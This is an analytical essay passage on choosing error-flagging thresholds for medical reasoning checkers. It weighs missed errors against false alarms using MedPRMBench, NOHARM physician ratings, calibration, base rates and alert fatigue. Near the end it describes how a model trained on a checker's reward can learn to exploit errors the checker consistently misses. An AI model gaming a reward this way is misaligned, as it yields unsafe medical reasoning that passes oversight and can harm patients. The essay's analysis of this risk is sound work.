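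The rule also ignores the type of error. A missed allergy and a needless scan get the same grade if they affect the same step and the same share of the chain. A separate numerical score does include the type, but its builders chose the weights themselves. The first version lists 1.0 for a missed danger and 0.2 for a needless step. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in the revision that physicians did not independently rate the grades. Even perfect grades would leave out the consequences of a false alarm.

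### What physicians' ratings of harm show

NOHARM comes closer to measuring the cost of a missed error. Its 100 cases are based on real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice. For each case, the researchers listed plausible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians rated each action without seeing each other's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9:

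| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Taking the action could do severe, moderate or mild harm |
| 4, 5, 6 | Uncertain |
| 7, 8, 9 | Leaving the action out could do mild, moderate or severe harm |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians gave the extreme rating. The published agreement of 95.5% was measured less strictly, since ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action counted as agreement even though they stand for three different levels of harm.

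Advice from 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the advice left out something the patient needed.

Omissions in this sense are faults in the advice, not in the checker, but they are related to missed errors because the trained MedPRMBench checker has its lowest recall on skipped prerequisites. If the same is true for natural errors, many of the errors a checker misses will be of a kind that physicians consider dangerous.

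The 80% figure probably overstates the share of omissions. The grading program, itself a language model, often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of its task. Omissions are also not always serious. The researchers included an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, and this adviser could have caused severe harm in only 37% of cases.

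*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions, gives another reason not to assume that every missed error is equally harmful. It scores the harm of omissions from 0 to 4. In one of its harm-reduction scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored 3.2, Llama 4 scored 2.0, and the other four models scored 0.2 or less, so missing an omission in that scenario would matter much more with some models' answers than with others'.

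None of these ratings measures the consequences of a false alarm. Wu and colleagues asked physicians to consider only medical harm to the patient, which excludes money and the doctor's time. Their main score weights mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24. The researchers chose those weights because they kept the ranking of the models stable, and did not derive them from measured harm. The weights therefore don't justify treating a miss as 24 times as bad as a false alarm.

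### A threshold from the two costs

A developer who can estimate the costs can calculate the threshold from them. Let *F* be the extra cost of flagging a correct step instead of accepting it, *M* the extra cost of accepting an erroneous step instead of flagging it, and *e* the probability that a step is erroneous.

- Flagging the step has an expected cost of (1 − *e*)*F*, because the flag is a mistake only if the step is correct.
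- Accepting it has an expected cost of *eM*, because accepting is a mistake only if the step is erroneous.

Flagging is the better choice when *eM* is at least (1 − *e*)*F*. Solving for *e* gives the rule:

flag the step if *e* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*)

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Flag at an error probability of |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.80 |
| Equal | 0.50 |
| 3 times | 0.25 |
| 9 times | 0.10 |
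| 99 times | 0.01 |

The checker's score *r* is the probability that a step is correct, so the probability of an error, *e*, is 1 − *r*. If a missed error does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the checker should flag every step that scores 0.9 or less. Zheng and colleagues use a fixed threshold of 0.5, which is right only if misses and false alarms do equal harm and the scores are accurate probabilities.

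### Why the probabilities must be trustworthy

The rule compares *e* with a ratio of costs, so the checker has to be calibrated. For example, about one in ten steps with an error probability of 0.1 should be wrong. AUROC cannot show whether a checker is calibrated. If a checker halved all its error probabilities, its AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.1 would flag only the steps that used to have an error probability of 0.2 or more.

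The revised MedPRMBench describes its checker's probabilities as calibrated. Even if they are accurate on its own test, they may be inaccurate elsewhere, because label noise can shift the probabilities a checker learns and errors are probably much rarer in use than in training.

The effect of rarer errors can be large. In MedPRMBench, nearly one step in five is erroneous, counting the clean chains. Suppose that in use, only one step in fifty is. The odds of an error fall from 1:4 to 1:49, so the checker's odds for each step should shrink by the same factor, 4/49 or about 0.08. (This assumes that erroneous and correct steps look the same as before and that only their shares have changed.)

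| Error probability according to the checker | Corrected for rarer errors |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.42 |

A developer who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag steps with a true error probability of at least 0.10. In this example, that corresponds to a threshold of 0.58 on the uncorrected output, which is slightly higher, and so more lenient, than the usual 0.5. Setting the uncorrected threshold at 0.10 would in effect treat a miss as about 110 times as bad as a false alarm.

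To make this correction, the developer needs to know how common errors are in the text the checker will be used on. The most direct way to find out is to have physicians label a random sample of that text. The developer can also use this sample to test whether the probabilities are accurate, although a small sample will contain few errors.

### Why PRMScore cannot choose the threshold

PRMScore weights its two F1 scores equally, but this is different from assuming that missed errors and false alarms cost the same. In the earlier ten-step example, the lenient checker's two missed errors cost 2*M*, and the strict checker's three false alarms cost 3*F*. If *M* and *F* are equal, the lenient checker has the lower cost, yet its PRMScore is slightly worse, at 0.69 against 0.70. The strict checker costs less only if a missed error costs more than 1.5 times as much as a false alarm.

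The PRMScores in MedPRMBench have another limitation. Zheng and colleagues calculate them only on corrupted chains, so false alarms on clean chains do not affect them.

Two of the checkers in the revision have nearly the same PRMScore despite different error rates. The one built on Qwen3-8B scores 86.6 and the one built on the smaller Qwen3-4B scores 86.4, but the smaller one catches 7.3 percentage points more of the erroneous steps and flags 4.0 points more of the clean chains.

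Suppose each checker reviews 10,000 chains, 500 of which contain errors, with about 3.4 errors each, the MedPRMBench average. The smaller checker would miss about 124 fewer erroneous steps but flag 380 more clean chains. Ignoring false alarms inside the flawed chains, it would be the better choice if missing an erroneous step did more than about three times as much harm as flagging a clean chain. If only 100 of the 10,000 chains contained errors, a miss would have to do about 16 times as much harm. A developer couldn't tell from the two PRMScores which checker to use.

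### How many alarms are real

The cost of false alarms depends on how many there are for each real one. The revised checker flags the first error in 92.3% of corrupted chains, so it raises an alarm on at least that share of them. It also flags 2.0% of clean chains. In 10,000 chains, its alarms would look like this:

| | 5% of chains contain an error | 1% of chains contain an error |
|---|---|---|
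| Flawed chains | 500 | 100 |
| Flawed chains flagged (at least) | 462 | 92 |
| Clean chains flagged | 190 | 198 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 71% | 32% |
| Flawed chains missed (at most) | 38 | 8 |

The checker is equally good in both columns. But when errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones, because there are so many clean chains. So as the medical model improves, each of its checker's alarms is less likely to be correct.

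The range of severe error rates in NOHARM suggests 5% is plausible, although NOHARM measured errors in advice on specialist questions, not in reasoning chains. If a quarter of chains contained errors, close to the rate for the worst system in NOHARM, about 94% of alarms would flag real errors.

Physician review considerably changes these figures. The checker trained on unreviewed labels flags 5.6% of clean chains, so it would raise 532 false alarms if 5% of chains contained errors. Even if it caught all 500 flawed chains, fewer than half of its alarms would be real, compared with about 70% for the checker trained on reviewed labels. The rewritten steps in the test may account for part of that gap.

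The table probably overstates how well the checker detects natural errors, because each corrupted chain contains several planted errors, which give the checker several chances to raise an alarm. If each of the 500 flawed chains contained only a skipped prerequisite, and the checker caught 53.4% of those, it would flag 267 flawed chains and miss 233. About 58% of its alarms would then be correct.

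### When a false alarm costs more than a second look

A doctor may respond to a false alarm by ordering an unnecessary test. Suppose a checker wrongly reports that a patient needs another blood test before receiving a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. If the doctor only rereads the plan, the delay is about a minute, but if the doctor orders the test, waiting for the result could push treatment past the 4.5-hour window. In the melanoma case, a false alarm on a safe treatment plan could delay treatment of an advanced cancer.

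Needless tests also carry risks. Wu and colleagues list unnecessary advanced imaging among the inappropriate actions for a simple urinary infection, along with opioids and a referral to the emergency room. A checker that often recommends more caution can lead to this kind of care.

The wording of an alarm may affect how a doctor responds. In *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* (Bahamonde, 2026), a physician distinguishes unverified statements from false ones. An X-ray the written case does not mention may still exist. An alarm that reads "no X-ray found in the case" gives the doctor a reason to look for it, while one that reads "error" may lead the doctor to discard a true finding.

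Frequent false alarms also teach clinicians to ignore alerts, including correct ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. According to a podcast headline on KevinMD, the site that published Bahamonde's article, doctors ignore up to 96% of electronic health record alerts. This is weak evidence, because "up to" gives only the top of a range and ignoring an irrelevant alert is the right decision. Most of these alerts also come from simpler systems than a trained checker.

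The randomized study in NOHARM provides better evidence that doctors do not always act on useful machine advice. Generalist physicians wrote better treatment plans when they had access to GPT-5.4, but they left out many of its appropriate recommendations. Adding all of the model's recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced plans that outscored both the physicians and the model. The physicians were reading advice they had asked for, not responding to alarms, so the study does not show alarm fatigue, but it does show that doctors can leave correct advice unused even without a stream of false alarms.

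Fatigue breaks the simple cost rule, which assumes that each false alarm costs the same amount and has no effect on other alarms. An invented example shows how a stricter checker can then do worse:

| | Moderate threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chains flagged (of 500) | 462 | 490 |
| Clean chains flagged (of 9,500) | 190 | 1,900 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 71% | 21% |
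| Share of alarms that clinicians act on | 80% | 40% |
| Flawed chains corrected | 370 | 196 |

The strict threshold catches 28 more flawed chains, but clinicians correct 174 fewer. The strict threshold would be worthwhile only if clinicians still acted on more than about 75% of the alarms, even though four in five were false. A developer can run a trial to measure how often clinicians act on real alarms at different thresholds. Their response rate could take weeks to settle, because clinicians need time to learn that most alarms are false.

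### The same checker in different uses

The argument that a miss is worse than a false alarm assumes that a person reviews each alarm, but a checker can also be used without that review.

| Use | A missed error | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting a clinician | The clinician may act on the error | The clinician spends time, may order a needless test, and trusts the next alarm less |
| Blocking an answer | The user receives the flawed answer | The user loses a sound answer |
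| Rewarding a model in training | The model learns to repeat the error | The model learns to avoid sound reasoning |

When a system blocks an answer and offers nothing in its place, the patient can be harmed by having no advice. In NOHARM, an imaginary adviser that gave no advice did worse, at 37%, than every language model tested, including the one at 24.6%. Blocking all of that model's answers would therefore have made things worse for patients with no other source of advice.

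The cost rule can take this into account. Let *H* be the harm from a flawed answer and *N* the harm from no answer, and assume that a sound answer does no harm. A false alarm costs *N*. A missed error costs only *H* − *N* more than a correct block, because blocking a flawed answer also leaves the patient without advice. Putting these into the rule gives:

block the answer if *e* ≥ *N* / *H*

If a flawed answer is ten times as harmful as no answer, the system should block an answer when its probability of error reaches 0.1. If a flawed answer is twice as harmful, the threshold rises to 0.5. If no answer is more harmful than a flawed one, the system should never block.

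Blocking an answer does much less harm when the system can try again or refer the question to a doctor. A second model could also review the flagged answer. In NOHARM, models generally did better when reviewing another model's advice than their own, by an average of 2.6 points on the main score. Teams of models improved on the best single model only when a strong model did the final review.

When a developer uses a checker's scores as a reward to train a medical model, nobody reviews individual alarms. A false alarm lowers the reward for sound reasoning, and a missed error raises the reward for flawed reasoning. If the checker often flags steps that suggest a diagnosis and then argue against it, as the label in the brain-bleed case would teach it to do, the medical model will learn to stop considering alternatives.

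An error missed in training data can do serious harm because the model may repeat it for thousands of patients. But missing some errors of a given kind does not necessarily teach the model to make them, because training favours the behaviour with the higher average reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted step and 0 for a flagged one. The revised MedPRMBench checker accepts 95.2% of the correct steps in corrupted chains and 46.6% of the steps that skip a prerequisite. At those rates, the average reward is about 0.95 for a step that includes the prerequisite and 0.47 for one that skips it, so training still favours including it.

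The danger is errors that the checker consistently misses. If the checker accepts one way of skipping the kidney check 98% of the time, the model scores slightly higher by using it than by doing the check. Training tries many versions of a chain and reinforces the highest-scoring ones, so it tends to find such gaps. For this use, a developer should care less about average recall than about whether any common kind of error scores as well as sound reasoning. Lowering the threshold for every step might not help, because these errors may score as high as correct steps.

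### One threshold or several

Some errors are much more dangerous than others, so a developer could use a lower threshold for steps where a mistake would do more harm. The cost rule supports this because *M* differs from step to step.

Suppose a checker accurately assigns an error probability of 0.2 to each of 100 treatment steps and 100 background steps, so each group contains 20 errors. A false alarm carries a penalty of 1 in both groups, while a missed error carries a penalty of 19 in a treatment step and 1 in a background step. The rule gives thresholds of 0.05 for treatment steps and 0.50 for background steps.

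| Policy | False alarms | Missed treatment errors | Missed background errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all 200 steps | 160 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Flag none | 0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Flag only the treatment steps | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

A single threshold must flag all of these steps or none, because they have the same score. Separate thresholds reduce the cost from 160 to 100 without improving the checker. They also halve the false alarms, which would help reduce alert fatigue.

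The reduction depends on sorting the steps correctly. Each treatment step put in the background group adds 3 to the total on average, because this avoids a false alarm 80% of the time but misses an error, which counts as 19, the other 20% of the time. If more than one in five treatment steps were in the wrong group, a single low threshold would give a lower total.

This sorting could use the pipeline's marks for how dangerous a mistake in each step would be, which do not depend on whether the step contains an error. MedPRMBench's severity grades would not work, because they apply to whole corrupted chains and a system in use cannot calculate them without knowing which steps are wrong. A developer could have physicians check a sample of the pipeline's marks, or rate common kinds of action as Wu and colleagues did. Rating "prescribes a drug" once takes far less time than rating every step that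 prescribes one, although a drug that is harmless for one patient can be dangerous for another.
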